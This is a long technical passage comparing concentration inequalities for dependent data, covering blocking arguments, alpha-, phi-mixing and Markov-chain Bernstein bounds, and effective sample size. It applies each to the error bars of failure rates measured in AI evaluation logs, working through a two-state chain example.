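Ziemann and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality lacks this advantage. It uses only the range, so blocking divides its effective sample size by τ even when the trials are independent. That reduction would be appropriate if every observation appeared τ times in a row. When correlations fade well before the blocks end, Bernstein's inequality avoids most of the reduction once the sample is large enough for the range term to be small.

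Theorem 1 requires the true variance of a block average, which an evaluator rarely knows. Theorems 2 and 3 replace it with an estimate from the same log, so β is the only quantity the evaluator has to assume. Theorem 2's estimate is too high on average by the square of the failure rate, which is small when failures are rare. Theorem 3 removes that bias but assumes stationarity.

Allowing for errors in these estimates makes the range part four times as large in Theorem 2 and about eight times as large in Theorem 3. If a log has no failures, only the range part remains. Theorem 2 then gives an upper limit of at least 47τ/n at 95% confidence, compared with 3/n from the zero-failure bound for independent trials.

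### Choosing τ for the two-state chain

In the chain of rare, persistent failures from the previous section, each trial copies the one before with probability λ = 0.9, the failure rate is 1%, and β(k) = 0.0198 × 0.9^k. Suppose the log has 10,000 trials and we want to keep the total penalty below 0.01, which leaves about 0.04 of the 0.05 for Bernstein's inequality.

With τ = 55 there are 90 blocks in each set and the penalty is 2 × 89 × 0.0198 × 0.9^55, or 0.0107. With τ = 56 there are 89 blocks in each set and the penalty is 0.0095, so 56 is the shortest block that works. (The last 32 trials don't fill a pair of blocks and drop out.)

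The variance of a block average is then 0.0028. Theorem 1 with c = ½ gives an error bar of ±5.0 percentage points, with 2.1 from the variance part and 2.9 from the range part. This is wide for a failure rate of 1%. The true standard error of k/n in this chain is about 0.43 points, so a normal approximation would give roughly ±0.9. Treating the trials as independent would give about ±0.2, which is far too narrow.

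The empirical versions are much looser at this sample size. The range part alone is 28 points in Theorem 2, and the same in Theorem 3 with c = ½. Getting it below one point in Theorem 2 would take about 430,000 trials.

More data shrinks the range part faster than the variance part. At 100,000 trials the required block length τ rises only to 75, because β falls geometrically and τ therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. Theorem 1's variance part is then 0.7 points and its range part is 0.4 points. If β fell like 1/k instead, τ would have to grow roughly with √n, and the range part would shrink no faster than the variance part.

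An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can also reduce the range part directly, because only underestimates matter and a block can contain at most τp fewer failures than expected. If the evaluator is confident from other evidence that p is below 5%, one-sided Bernstein inequalities for the two sets give a range part of 0.15 points and a variance part of 1.6. The upper limit would then be about 1.7 points above the measured rate, assuming the block variance is known. The theorems in the table bound errors in every direction, so they can't use the smaller one-sided range.

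Mirzaei and colleagues choose the smallest τ that keeps δ(τ) positive, because their bounds rose steadily with τ in simulations. In the two-state chain, this gives τ = 43. The penalty then uses 0.049 of the 0.05 available, the logarithm nearly doubles, and the range part is 4.4 points. The best τ is around 50, with a range part of 2.8 points, so reserving about a fifth of δ for the penalty is close to optimal here.

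In their simulations of a standard random process whose correlations fade quickly, the empirical bounds shrank at about 1/n over moderate sample sizes, faster than the usual 1/√n. They attribute this to the quick fading. But a bound also shrinks like 1/n whenever its range part dominates, as in the 10,000-trial example, and then the fast rate is a sign that the bound is still wide.

### When the assumed decay is wrong

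All of these calculations used the true λ. Suppose the evaluator assumes 0.9 and sets τ = 56, but the trials persist for longer:

| True λ | Penalty at τ = 56 | τ needed for a penalty below 0.01 | Blocks in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0095 | 56 | 89 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 103 | 48 |
| 0.98 | 1.12 | about 220 | 22 |

With λ = 0.95, failures come in runs of about twenty instead of ten. The guaranteed error probability rises from 5% to about 24%, and with λ = 0.98 there is no guarantee. In practice the interval may still cover the true rate because it was so wide, but the theorem no longer implies that it does. Estimating the variance from the data, as in Theorems 2 and 3, corrects the variance part for the stronger correlation, but τ and the penalty are still computed from the wrong β.

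The constant in front of the decay also matters. Someone who knew that β falls like 0.9^k, but didn't know the factor of 0.0198, might cautiously use a factor of 1. The required block length would then be 89, and the range part would grow by more than half.

For the service that switches between two model versions about once every 100,000 trials, no block length gives a useful bound on the long-run failure rate. At a gap of 10,000 trials α is still about 0.2, so β is at least 0.4 at every shorter gap. With two blocks in each set, the penalty is therefore at least 0.8. With one block in each set the penalty disappears, but the range part exceeds 100 points. An evaluator who knew β would see that the log can't support a useful bound, but one who relied on the log alone would probably choose τ = 1.

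### Keeping one trial from each stretch

A simpler variant keeps single, widely spaced trials instead of whole blocks. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) takes one "anchor" from each stretch of data to bound the error of a forecasting model. Wider spacing brings the anchors closer to independence but leaves fewer of them.

This variant suits logs without failures. *SkillWrapper* (2025), a paper on robot planning, uses it to bound the error of a learned model that made no mistakes on the data. If we keep m spaced trials, the probability that all of them pass is at most (1 − p)^m plus the penalty (m − 1)β. For example, if an evaluator has 10,000 trials without a failure and knows only that the sequence is a two-state chain with λ = 0.9, keeping every 62nd trial leaves 161 and gives an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate.

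Using the chain's structure gives a much tighter limit. After a success, the next trial fails with probability 0.1p, so a log of n trials has no failures with probability about exp(−0.1pn). Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit of 0.3% on p. The limit from spaced trials is more than six times as high because it discards 61 of every 62 trials and uses nothing about the chain except β.

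In *SkillWrapper* the data come from separate episodes, and the policy that collects them can change from one episode to the next. The proof conditions on everything that happened before each episode, so the mixing penalty applies only to trials within an episode, and there is no penalty if the analyst keeps one trial per episode.

### The device in recent AI papers

Most recent uses of the block argument in machine learning concern a model trained or tested on one long trajectory. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), for example, applies Yu's argument to estimating a decision rule's performance from data that another rule collected. The order of magnitude of τ is often enough for such papers, and their recipes can give loose bounds with actual numbers.

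*Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) combines Bernstein's inequality with the odd blocks. If β falls like exp(−cτ), it recommends a τ of ln(n/δ)/c, rounded up. For the two-state chain, with δ = 0.01 in this formula, τ is 132, more than twice the 56 that suffice. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) tracks constants more carefully. It bounds β(k) by C|λ₂|^k, where λ₂ is an eigenvalue of the Markov chain's transition matrix (0.9 in the two-state chain), and carries C through to the final result, so a reader who knows the transition matrix can compute it.

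The example closest to language-model evaluation is an optional lemma in *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for fine-tuning several language models that take turns writing into a shared transcript. To judge whether an update improves the team, *TeamTR* averages results over prompt groups, each with one prompt and several runs. Its main guarantee assumes that the groups are independent. The lemma covers the case where many groups come from a single long stream of output.

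The lemma keeps only the odd blocks, of length ℓ, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to their averages. For a stationary sequence of group results between −B and B, the probability that the average of the m retained blocks misses the true mean by more than ε is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2B^2}\right) + 2(m-1)\beta(\ell).$$

Xie and colleagues suggest choosing a lag at which β is small and treating the number of retained blocks as the effective sample size. They give no method for finding such a lag, and they consider the lemma unnecessary when independent groups are available.

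For a stationary sequence, the odd and even blocks have the same mean, so we can drop the even blocks and still estimate it. Applying one-sided Bernstein to the odd blocks alone gives a slightly tighter guarantee than recombining the two sets, because the bound has only one penalty and we don't need to split δ(τ). Including the even blocks probably makes the estimate more accurate, but the proof can't use that to tighten the bound.

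In the two-state chain with 89 retained blocks, the lemma gives an error bar of ±15 percentage points, three times as wide as the one from Theorem 1. The lemma's bound is looser because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each block average lies between 0 and 1, while the standard deviation of a block average is only about 0.05.

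## Bernstein inequalities for alpha-mixing and phi-mixing sequences

The block argument requires β to decay with distance. There are also Bernstein inequalities that assume α decays, which is the weakest of the three conditions, or that φ decays, which is the strongest. The best known α inequalities contain a constant whose numerical value isn't given, so an evaluator can't compute an error bar from them.

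### Equal gaps and the bound of Modha and Masry

In the proof for independent trials, the expected value of an exponential splits into a product with one factor per trial. In 1962 Ildar Ibragimov published a covariance inequality that does nearly the same for α-mixing sequences. Let Z₁, …, Zₘ be bounded, non-negative quantities computed from separate stretches of the sequence, and let α be the coefficient at the gap between stretches. Then

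$$\mathbb{E}(Z_1\cdots Z_m) \le \mathbb{E}(Z_1)\cdots\mathbb{E}(Z_m) + (m-1)\,\alpha\,\max Z_1\cdots\max Z_m.$$

In a Bernstein proof, each Z is exp(t × the sum of one stretch) for some positive t, so the product of maxima grows exponentially with m. The coefficient α must be small enough to cancel that growth, so if α falls geometrically as the gap widens, the gap must be roughly proportional to m. But m stretches with gaps of that size take up about m² trials, so n trials provide only about √n stretches.

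Modha and Masry's 1996 inequality has exactly this cost. They split the sequence into interleaved subsequences, each made of every τ-th trial. In the form that Hang and colleagues give, the sequence is stationary and α(k) is at most c·exp(−bk^γ) for positive constants b and γ. The probability of an error of at least ε in a given direction is then at most

$$\left(1+4e^{-2}c\right)\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2s^2+2B\varepsilon/3}\right), \qquad \tau=\left\lceil (8n/b)^{1/(\gamma+1)}\right\rceil,\quad m=\lfloor n/\tau\rfloor.$$

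The exponent is the same as for independent trials, with s² and B as before, except that m, the number of trials in one subsequence, replaces n. Every constant has a numerical value.

In the two-state chain of rare, persistent failures, b is 0.105, c is 0.0099 and γ is 1. With 10,000 trials, τ is 872 and m is only 11, so the 95% error bar is about ±25 percentage points. Theorem 1 of Mirzaei and colleagues gave ±5.0 points for the same chain, although that bound used β and the true variance of a block. A hundred times as many trials would raise m only tenfold, to 114, and narrow the error bar to ±3.8 points.

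### Two inequalities with logarithmic factors

Merlevède and colleagues reduce the loss from a square root to logarithms. They assume that α(k) is at most exp(−2ck) for some positive c and every gap k, and that the observations are bounded. They don't assume stationarity. Their first inequality bounds the probability of an error of at least ε by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{C\,n\varepsilon^2}{B^2+B\varepsilon(\log n)(\log\log n)}\right)$$

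when n is at least 4. The second bound is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{C\,n\varepsilon^2}{v^2+B^2/n+B\varepsilon(\log n)^2}\right).$$

To find v², take each trial's variance plus twice the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with later trials, and use the largest result. For the two-state chain this is the long-run variance, 0.188. C is a positive constant that depends only on c and may differ between the two inequalities. (The paper prints both for errors in either direction, without a factor of 2 in front. That can't be right for very small errors: an odd number of fair coin tosses never splits evenly, so some error is certain, while the printed bounds are below 1.)

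The first inequality has the smaller range term, but its variance term is the worst case, B², as in Hoeffding's inequality. The second becomes tighter when the variance is small, as it is when failures are rare. For the two-state chain with 10,000 trials and an error of one percentage point, the denominator is 1.18 in the first and 1.03 in the second. If C were the same in both, the second inequality would be tighter for errors below about 1.2 points and the first for larger ones.

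For errors of a fixed size, both bounds are worse than the independent one by a factor that grows with the logarithms. In practice, an evaluator with more data wants a narrower error bar, which means a smaller ε. The range term shrinks with ε, so the variance term eventually determines the width of the error bar.

### Where the logarithms come from

The proof starts like the one for independent trials, by bounding the expected value of exp(t × sum). For independent trials, t can be almost as large as 3/B. Dependence lowers this limit, which makes the range term in the final bound larger.

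Merlevède and colleagues avoid the √n loss by making the gaps unequal. They delete a share δ from the middle of a stretch of A trials, then delete the same share from the middle of each remaining piece, and so on. The construction resembles that of a Cantor set, which repeatedly removes the middle third of every interval. The gaps are longer between longer stretches, so the deletions are large only where the product of maxima is large.

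At the first step, α at the gap of δA trials is at most about exp(−cδA). The exponential of the sum can be as large as exp(tBA), so α is small enough to offset it only if tB is smaller than roughly cδ. There are about log A / log 2 rounds of deletion, and each removes at most a share δ of the original stretch. Setting δ to log 2 / (2 log A) therefore keeps at least half of the trials. It also limits t to about c/(B log A), which puts the first logarithm into the range term.

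With 10,000 trials, δ is 3.8%. The first gap is 376 trials long, and the two gaps in the next round are each 181 trials long. After 12 rounds, about 63% of the trials remain.

The average includes the other 37% of trials, so the proof has to cover them too. It joins these deleted trials into a shorter sequence and applies the same construction to that. Any two trials were at least as far apart in the old sequence as they are in the new one, so the new sequence mixes at least as fast. Each repetition leaves over at most half of the trials it started with. A separate lemma then combines the pieces without assuming anything about their dependence, but the combined bound adds up their range terms.

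For the second inequality, the repetitions continue until only a few trials are left. This takes about log n / log 2 repetitions, each with a range term of order log n, so the total is of order (log n)². For the first inequality, the proof stops after about log log n repetitions, once at most n/log n trials remain. It bounds the remainder with a cruder inequality whose variance term is too large by a factor of log n. This factor cancels because the remainder is short, but the resulting variance term is nB², so a small variance v² no longer tightens the bound.

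The proof uses α only to bound the covariance between single trials and the covariance between exponentials of sums. Merlevède and colleagues point out that a weaker coefficient, restricted to functions that never decrease when an outcome increases, would therefore be enough. This coefficient would still have to be small at every gap, so slow switching between model versions would still be a problem.

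### A constant without a number

Neither inequality gives an error bar without a value for C. With the missing factor of 2 restored, the second inequality would give an error bar of about ±6.4 percentage points for the two-state chain with 10,000 trials if C were ½, and more than ±100 points if C were 0.01. Knowing c exactly doesn't give a value for C, because the theorem states only that a suitable C exists for each c.

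For the two-state chain, the largest c that satisfies the assumption is 0.053. With this value and the constants from the proof, the range terms of the nine repetitions in the second inequality add up to an error of more than 300 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing this part of the error below one point would take about 11 million trials. A more careful proof might give a much tighter bound, but an evaluator can't base a published interval on that possibility.

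The same paper contains a corollary with an explicit constant. It has no logarithm in the range term, but it has one in the variance term:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{4DB^2\log n+4B\varepsilon/\min(c,1)}\right),$$

where D is 6.2(1 + 8Σα(k)) + 1/c + 8/c² + 2/(c log 2). In the two-state chain D is about 2,970, nearly all of it from 8/c², which grows with the square of the memory length. With 10,000 trials, the formula doesn't fall below 0.9 even for the largest possible error. An error bar of ±5 points would take about 340 million trials.

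These huge constants come from the method of proof. Merlevède and colleagues also prove a moderate deviations principle for stationary sequences whose total variance keeps growing with n. It covers errors that are large compared with the standard error but shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. The logarithm of the probability of such an error eventually matches that of a normal distribution with the true long-run variance. This supports using ordinary normal error bars for very long logs, but it gives no minimum length.

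A companion paper, *A Bernstein type inequality and moderate deviations for weakly dependent sequences* (Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio, 2009), treats slower decay, where α(k) is at most exp(−ck^γ) with γ below 1. For bounded observations, its bound for a sum of size x is roughly

$$(n+1)\exp\left(-x^{\gamma}/C_1\right)+\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{C_2(1+nV)}\right),$$

where V is defined like v². If γ is ½, very large errors become rarer only as exp(−√x), since one long stretch of strong dependence can produce them. The bound holds for the largest error of the running total at any point up to n, so it would cover an evaluator who watches the results and stops early. But C₁ and C₂ again have no numerical values.

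### Samson's bound for φ-mixing sequences

The logarithmic factors disappear if the φ-mixing coefficients decay fast enough. Samson (2000), in *Concentration of measure inequalities for Markov chains and Φ-mixing processes*, proved inequalities whose constants do not depend on the sample size. The coefficients account for every possible history, so even a rare one that made the next thousand trials fail together would raise them noticeably.

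Anyone who wants to use Samson's result has to be careful about which version to copy. Hang and colleagues quote it as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8K(4s^2+B\varepsilon)}\right), \qquad K=\sum_{k\ge1}\sqrt{\varphi(k)}.$$

For independent trials every φ(k) is zero, so K and the bound on the probability of any nonzero error are both zero. This is impossible, since an average of independent coin tosses can differ from its mean.

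Alquier and Wintenberger (2012), in *Fast rates in learning with dependent observations*, restate the inequality from Samson's proof with

$$K=1+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{\varphi(k)}.$$

In their version, the observations are stationary and lie between −M and M. The logarithm of the expected value of exp(t × (sum − its mean)) is at most 8Kns²t² for t between 0 and 1/(MK²). Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, turn this into a tail bound by choosing t:

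$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{32Ks^2+2K^2M\varepsilon}\right).$$

K therefore appears linearly in the variance term and squared in the range term. The linear dependence agrees with a separate calculation. A standard inequality for φ-mixing sequences bounds the covariance between two trials k steps apart by 2s²√φ(k), so the long-run variance is at most s²(1 + 4Σ√φ(k)), which is less than 4Ks². A normal tail with that variance would need only 8Ks² in the denominator, a quarter of the 32Ks² in the bound.

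For independent trials K is 1, and the variance part of the error bar is four times as wide as in the ordinary Bernstein inequality. In the two-state chain K is 19.4. For 0/1 outcomes, subtracting ½ from each outcome lets us set M to ½, which gives an error bar of ±15 points with 10,000 trials. The version without the leading 1 and the square would give about ±8 points, but no proof supports that narrower error bar. With a million trials the range term matters much less, and the corrected bound gives ±0.55 points, compared with about ±0.09 from a normal approximation.

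Emmanuel Rio proved a Hoeffding inequality for the same kind of sequence, which Ballarin and colleagues also use. It needs neither the variance nor stationarity. The probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most

$$\sqrt{e}\,\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\theta B^2}\right), \qquad \theta=1+4\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\varphi(k).$$

In the two-state chain, θ is 36.6, and Rio's bound with 10,000 trials gives an error bar of ±16 points, almost the same as Samson's. At this sample size, Samson's range term is so large that knowing failures are rare barely narrows the error bar. With a million trials, Rio's bound gives ±1.6 points, about three times Samson's.

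Hang and Steinwart (2015), in *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems*, take a different route. Their theorem covers stationary sequences with φ(k) at most c·exp(−bk^γ), as well as some chaotic dynamical systems that are not even α-mixing. The bound is

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8(\log n)^{2/\gamma}(s^2+B\varepsilon/3)}\right).$$

The theorem gives numerical values for all its constants, and the decay rate affects the formula only through γ. But it requires n to be at least e^(3/b), among other conditions. For the two-state chain with γ = 1, this minimum is about 2.3 trillion trials. Describing the same decay with a smaller γ and a larger b lowers the minimum n but raises the power of the logarithm, so the bound is still not useful for an evaluation log of ordinary size.

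These φ bounds all assume that the evaluator knows how fast φ falls, which can't be learned from a log without failures, like version B. Alquier, Li and Wintenberger (2012) make an assumption about the same sum of square roots in *Prediction of time series by statistical learning*, and acknowledge that in practice one cannot know whether data satisfy it.

### Markov chains and the necessity of log n

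More can be proved when the sequence is a function of a Markov chain. Adamczak (2008), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, gives a bound for chains that forget their starting state geometrically fast:

$$C\exp\left(-\frac{n}{C}\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2},\frac{\varepsilon}{\log n}\right)\right).$$

Here σ² is the long-run variance, and C depends on the chain and on the bound for the observations. One logarithm remains, instead of the two for general α-mixing sequences. We can explain this logarithm by cutting the chain at random times when it starts afresh. The pieces between these times are independent, and their lengths have a roughly exponential tail, so the longest of n pieces is typically about log n trials long. If every trial in that piece fails, it acts like a single observation of size log n.

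Again C has no numerical value. Hang and colleagues quote the bound without C, as exp(−nε²/(σ² + Bε log n)), and that version is false. Independent tosses of a fair coin form a simple Markov chain, and the probability of at least 5,200 heads in 10,000 tosses is about 0.00003. The quoted formula gives about 0.000008, which is four times too small. The exponent for independent data has 2σ² in the denominator, so no valid bound of this form can omit the factor of 2.

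Michał Lemańczyk has given evidence that the factor log n is necessary, and an example suggests why. Suppose trials come in episodes, and each episode's length is drawn at its start from a geometric distribution with mean 10. The state of the chain records the episode's length and the current position in it. Every trial in an episode of at least 67 trials counts as a failure. A log of 10,000 trials contains about 1,000 episodes, and on average one of them is that long. The number of such long episodes is roughly Poisson with mean 1, and each adds at least 67 failures. A Bernstein bound on the total number of failures therefore needs a range term proportional to the number of failures in one long episode.

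As the number of trials n grows, we can raise the threshold above 67 so that a log still contains only a few long episodes. The threshold then grows like log n, although the chain hasn't changed. In a bound that holds for every definition of failure, no constant that depends only on the chain can replace this log n factor. If the evaluator fixes the definition before collecting more data, the clusters of failures stop growing.

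This chain is α-mixing but not φ-mixing. An episode may have any number of trials left, so for every k some possible past determines the next k outcomes. Samson's inequality, which has no logarithm, therefore doesn't apply to this chain.

### Bounds from the spectral gap

Markov chains also have explicit bounds without a logarithm. These bounds depend on λ, the largest correlation between a function of the current state and a function of the next state. The difference 1 − λ is a spectral gap of the chain. In the two-state chain, λ is 0.9. In the episode example, λ is 1 because a trial inside an episode determines the next one, so these bounds don't apply there.

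Bai Jiang, Qiang Sun and Jianqing Fan published such an inequality in 2018. For a stationary chain with λ between 0 and 1, the probability of an error of at least ε in a given direction is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\left(\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}s^2+\frac{5}{1-\lambda}B\varepsilon\right)}\right).$$

In the two-state chain, the variance factor (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) is 19, and 19s² is exactly the long-run variance. With 10,000 trials, the error bar is ±4.0 points, the narrowest of the general bounds in this section and narrower than Mirzaei and colleagues' ±5.0. Jiang, Sun and Fan also object to an earlier proof of a similar inequality for general state spaces, but their objection doesn't apply to chains with finitely many states, such as this one.

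The inequality requires a value for λ, but from a log of 10,000 trials we can only estimate that the relaxation time 1/(1 − λ) is between 6 and 25 trials. Over that range, the error bar grows from ±2.5 to ±9.5 points. A cautious evaluator would have to use the wider error bar and also allow for the chance that the estimated range misses the true value. For conversations, λ is unknown and may be very close to 1.

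Huang and Li (2024), in *Bernstein-type Inequalities for Markov Chains and Markov Processes*, replace the spectral gap with an iterated Poincaré inequality. Their result covers chains that look different forwards and backwards in time, for which an ordinary spectral gap can be a poor guide. This condition may in principle suit conversations and agent runs better, since their transcripts only grow, but evaluators would still have to show that the system under test satisfies it.

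For the two-state chain itself we don't need any of these general theorems. The expected value of exp(t × number of failures) grows with each trial by a factor equal to the larger eigenvalue of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.999 & 0.001\,e^{t}\\ 0.099 & 0.901\,e^{t}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries are the chain's transition probabilities, with those that lead to a failure multiplied by e^t. If we choose t to give the tightest bound in each direction, the measured rate in 10,000 trials lies between 0.17% and 2.5% with at least 95% probability when the true rate is 1%. The general bounds are several times wider because they cover every sequence with the same coefficient. An evaluator who knows the transition probabilities should therefore calculate with them directly. An evaluator can't safely assume a value for the coefficient without knowing those probabilities.

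### The bounds compared

Every bound below has the form exp(−nε²/D), apart from a constant factor in front. The last column gives the 95% error bar for the two-state chain with 10,000 trials, assuming the evaluator knows the relevant coefficients exactly. C is an unspecified constant that differs from row to row.

| Result | Main assumption | D | Constants usable? | Error bar, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
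| Merlevède and colleagues, first inequality | α(k) ≤ exp(−2ck) | (B² + Bε log n log log n)/C | No | None |
| Merlevède and colleagues, second inequality | α(k) ≤ exp(−2ck) | (v² + B²/n + Bε(log n)²)/C | No | None |
| Merlevède and colleagues, corollary | α(k) ≤ exp(−2ck) | 4DₐB² log n + 4Bε/min(c, 1), where Dₐ is the constant called D in the corollary | Yes, but very large | Over 100 |
| Modha and Masry | Stationary, α(k) ≤ c·exp(−bk^γ) | (n/m)(2s² + 2Bε/3) | Yes | ±25 |
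| Samson, corrected | Stationary, known sum of √φ(k) | 32Ks² + 2K²Mε | Yes | ±15 |
| Rio | Known sum of φ(k) | 2θB² | Yes | ±16 |
| Hang and Steinwart | Stationary, φ(k) ≤ c·exp(−bk^γ) | 8(log n)^(2/γ)(s² + Bε/3) | Yes, for very large n | None |
| Adamczak | Stationary Markov chain, geometric forgetting | C·max(σ², ε log n) | No | None |
| Jiang, Sun and Fan | Stationary Markov chain, known λ < 1 | 2s²(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + 10Bε/(1 − λ) | Yes | ±4.0 |

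## Effective sample size: one name for two quantities

Analysts often summarize the effect of dependence with an effective sample size, a number that replaces n in a formula for independent trials. The name refers to two different quantities. The older one is the number of independent trials whose average would have the same variance as the average of the dependent trials. The newer one is the number that gives a tail bound for dependent data the same form as Bernstein's inequality. For the two-state chain with λ = 0.9 and 10,000 trials, the first is 526, and the second is 100, 118, 1,086 or 10,000, depending on the theorem.

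### Matching the variance

The variance of a sum is the total of all variances and covariances. In a stationary sequence of n trials, n − k pairs lie k steps apart, and each pair enters the total twice. If σ² is the variance of one trial and ρₖ is the autocorrelation at gap k, the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

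$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum(1-k/n)\rho_k}\approx\frac{n}{1+2\sum\rho_k}.$$

The approximation is good when the correlations fade well before the log ends. In the two-state chain, ρₖ = 0.9^k, which sums to 9 over k ≥ 1. The denominator is therefore 19, and 10,000 trials have an effective sample size of about 526, regardless of the failure rate.

*Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) traces the variance formula to a 1935 paper by the geophysicist Julius Bartels. Bayley and Hammersley introduced the term "effective number of independent observations" in 1946, but their approximate formula was wrong by a factor of two.

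Zięba also shows that if we sample a continuous process more and more often over a fixed recording time, n_eff approaches a ceiling. Similarly, if an agent's unwanted behaviour typically lasts several minutes, scoring its run every second instead of every minute gives sixty times as many trials but almost no extra information.

Dependence can also raise n_eff above n, when the correlation between trials is negative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), a study of how many human comparisons it takes to tell two models apart, states that dependence "can only reduce effective sample size", but this is true only of positive correlation. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 prompts without replacement from a pool of 1,000, runs each once, and wants the failure rate of the pool. If each prompt always gives the same outcome, any two trials have a correlation of −1/999, because drawing one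 failing prompt leaves fewer to draw. The 500 trials then estimate the failure rate as precisely as 999 independent ones would.

The sample autocorrelations calculated from a log always add up to −½ over all gaps, so using all of them in the approximate formula for n_eff makes the denominator zero. The analyst has to stop the sum at some gap and assume that the correlations beyond it are negligible.

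The variance σ² is also harder to estimate than n_eff implies. Zięba gives a separate effective number for estimating the variance, about 1,049 for the two-state chain, which implies a typical error of 4%. The underlying formula requires roughly normal data, although the paper says it doesn't depend on the distribution. When failures are rare, the variance of a 0/1 outcome is almost equal to the failure rate, so the estimates of both have nearly the same relative error. For the two-state chain that error is 43%, about ten times what the formula gives.

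### Repeated runs and the limit of 1/ρ

The same formula covers clusters. Two runs of one prompt have the same correlation ρ whether they are neighbours or 19 runs apart. If every ρₖ equals ρ, the bracket in the variance formula becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m runs. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this factor the design effect. When the clusters are independent of each other and equal in size, all n trials together are worth

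$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* reports that Donner, Birkett and Buck described this correction for medical trials and that it works for binary outcomes. Veterinary researchers who test several animals per farm face a similar problem to the evaluator's. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that their effective sample is smaller than the number of animals, which makes the estimated prevalence of a disease less certain.

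Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with ρ = 0.05 and 20 people per cluster, where the design effect is 1.95. Version A of the worked example has the same cluster size but ρ = 0.5, so its design effect is 10.5 and its 10,000 trials have an effective sample size of 952.

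For a single cluster, we can rewrite the formula as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}.$$

As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.5, one prompt counts as at most two independent trials: twenty runs give 1.90, and a thousand give 1.998. The 500 prompts together therefore count as at most 1,000 independent trials, and only new prompts can raise that limit.

With a budget of 10,000 trials and ρ = 0.5, the choice of design makes a large difference:

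| Prompts | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 3 | 3,333 |
| 500 | 20 | 10.5 | 952 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 198 |

These numbers apply to the failure rate over a population of prompts. If the estimand is the failure rate on those 500 prompts alone, the runs are independent and the ceiling no longer applies.

A mixing sequence has no such ceiling. Its correlations fade as trials get further apart, so n_eff grows in proportion to n once the log is long enough. Runs of one prompt stay correlated however far apart they are, so mixing theorems don't remove their ceiling.

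Clusters of unequal size need a different m. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests the average cluster size when sizes vary little, or the largest size as a cautious choice. But prompt families can vary enormously in size. Suppose that 50 of 100 prompts come from one template and the other 50 are unrelated, with ρ = 0.2 within the template. The average cluster size is about 2, which gives a design effect of 1.2 and makes the 100 prompts equivalent to 84 independent ones. The correct m is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. This is 25.5, which gives a design effect of 5.9 and reduces the equivalent number to 17. Using the largest cluster gives 9, which is too pessimistic but safe.

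### Matching a tail bound

Hang and colleagues define the effective number of observations differently. They write the known inequalities for stationary sequences in one common form, in which the probability of an error of at least ε in a given direction is at most

$$C\exp\left(-\frac{n_{\text{eff}}\,\varepsilon^2}{c_\sigma s^2+c_B B\varepsilon}\right)$$

once n is large enough. For independent trials, C is 1, c_σ is 2, c_B is 2/3 and n_eff is n. When they introduce the term, they quote Zięba's description of the variance version, although their own n_eff comes from a bound.

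The table below gives their results, with natural logarithms and values for 10,000 trials. C-mixing is a form of mixing that measures the past's effect only on well-behaved functions of a later observation, such as smooth functions.

| Type of process | Effective number | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | n | 10,000 |
| α-mixing, α(k) ≤ c·exp(−bk^γ) | n^(γ/(γ+1)) | 100 if γ = 1 |
| The same, with γ at least 1 | n/(log n)² | 118 |
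| Geometrically α-mixing Markov chain | n/log n | 1,086 |
| φ-mixing | n | 10,000 |
| C-mixing, coefficient ≤ c·exp(−bk^γ) | n/(log n)^(2/γ) | 118 if γ = 1 |
| C-mixing, coefficient ≤ c/k^γ with γ above 2 | n^((γ−2)/(γ+1)) | 10 if γ = 3 |

The two-state chain meets the conditions of the two α-mixing rows, the Markov row, and the φ-mixing row, so the table gives it four different effective numbers, which can't all describe how much information the log contains.

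The definition of n_eff doesn't fix a unique number. Doubling n_eff, c_σ and c_B together leaves the bound unchanged. Only the growth of n_eff with n has a clear meaning, and we can't compare two entries without their constants. For example, √n is larger than n/(log n)² for samples of a few thousand, although the latter comes from the stronger theorem. The order reverses at about 5,500 trials.

The entry "n" for φ-mixing sequences is the most misleading, because it implies that dependence does not reduce the effective sample size. The reduction comes from the constants, where c_σ is 32 times the sum of √φ(k). In the corrected version of Samson's inequality, K replaces that sum and is 19.4 for the two-state chain, so the variance term is 32 × 19.4 × s², or about 621s², compared with 2s² for independent trials. For 10,000 trials of the chain, the variance term in Samson's bound is therefore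 as large as the one in Bernstein's inequality for 32 independent trials. The entry is right about growth, since a log ten times as long would have ten times the effective sample size.

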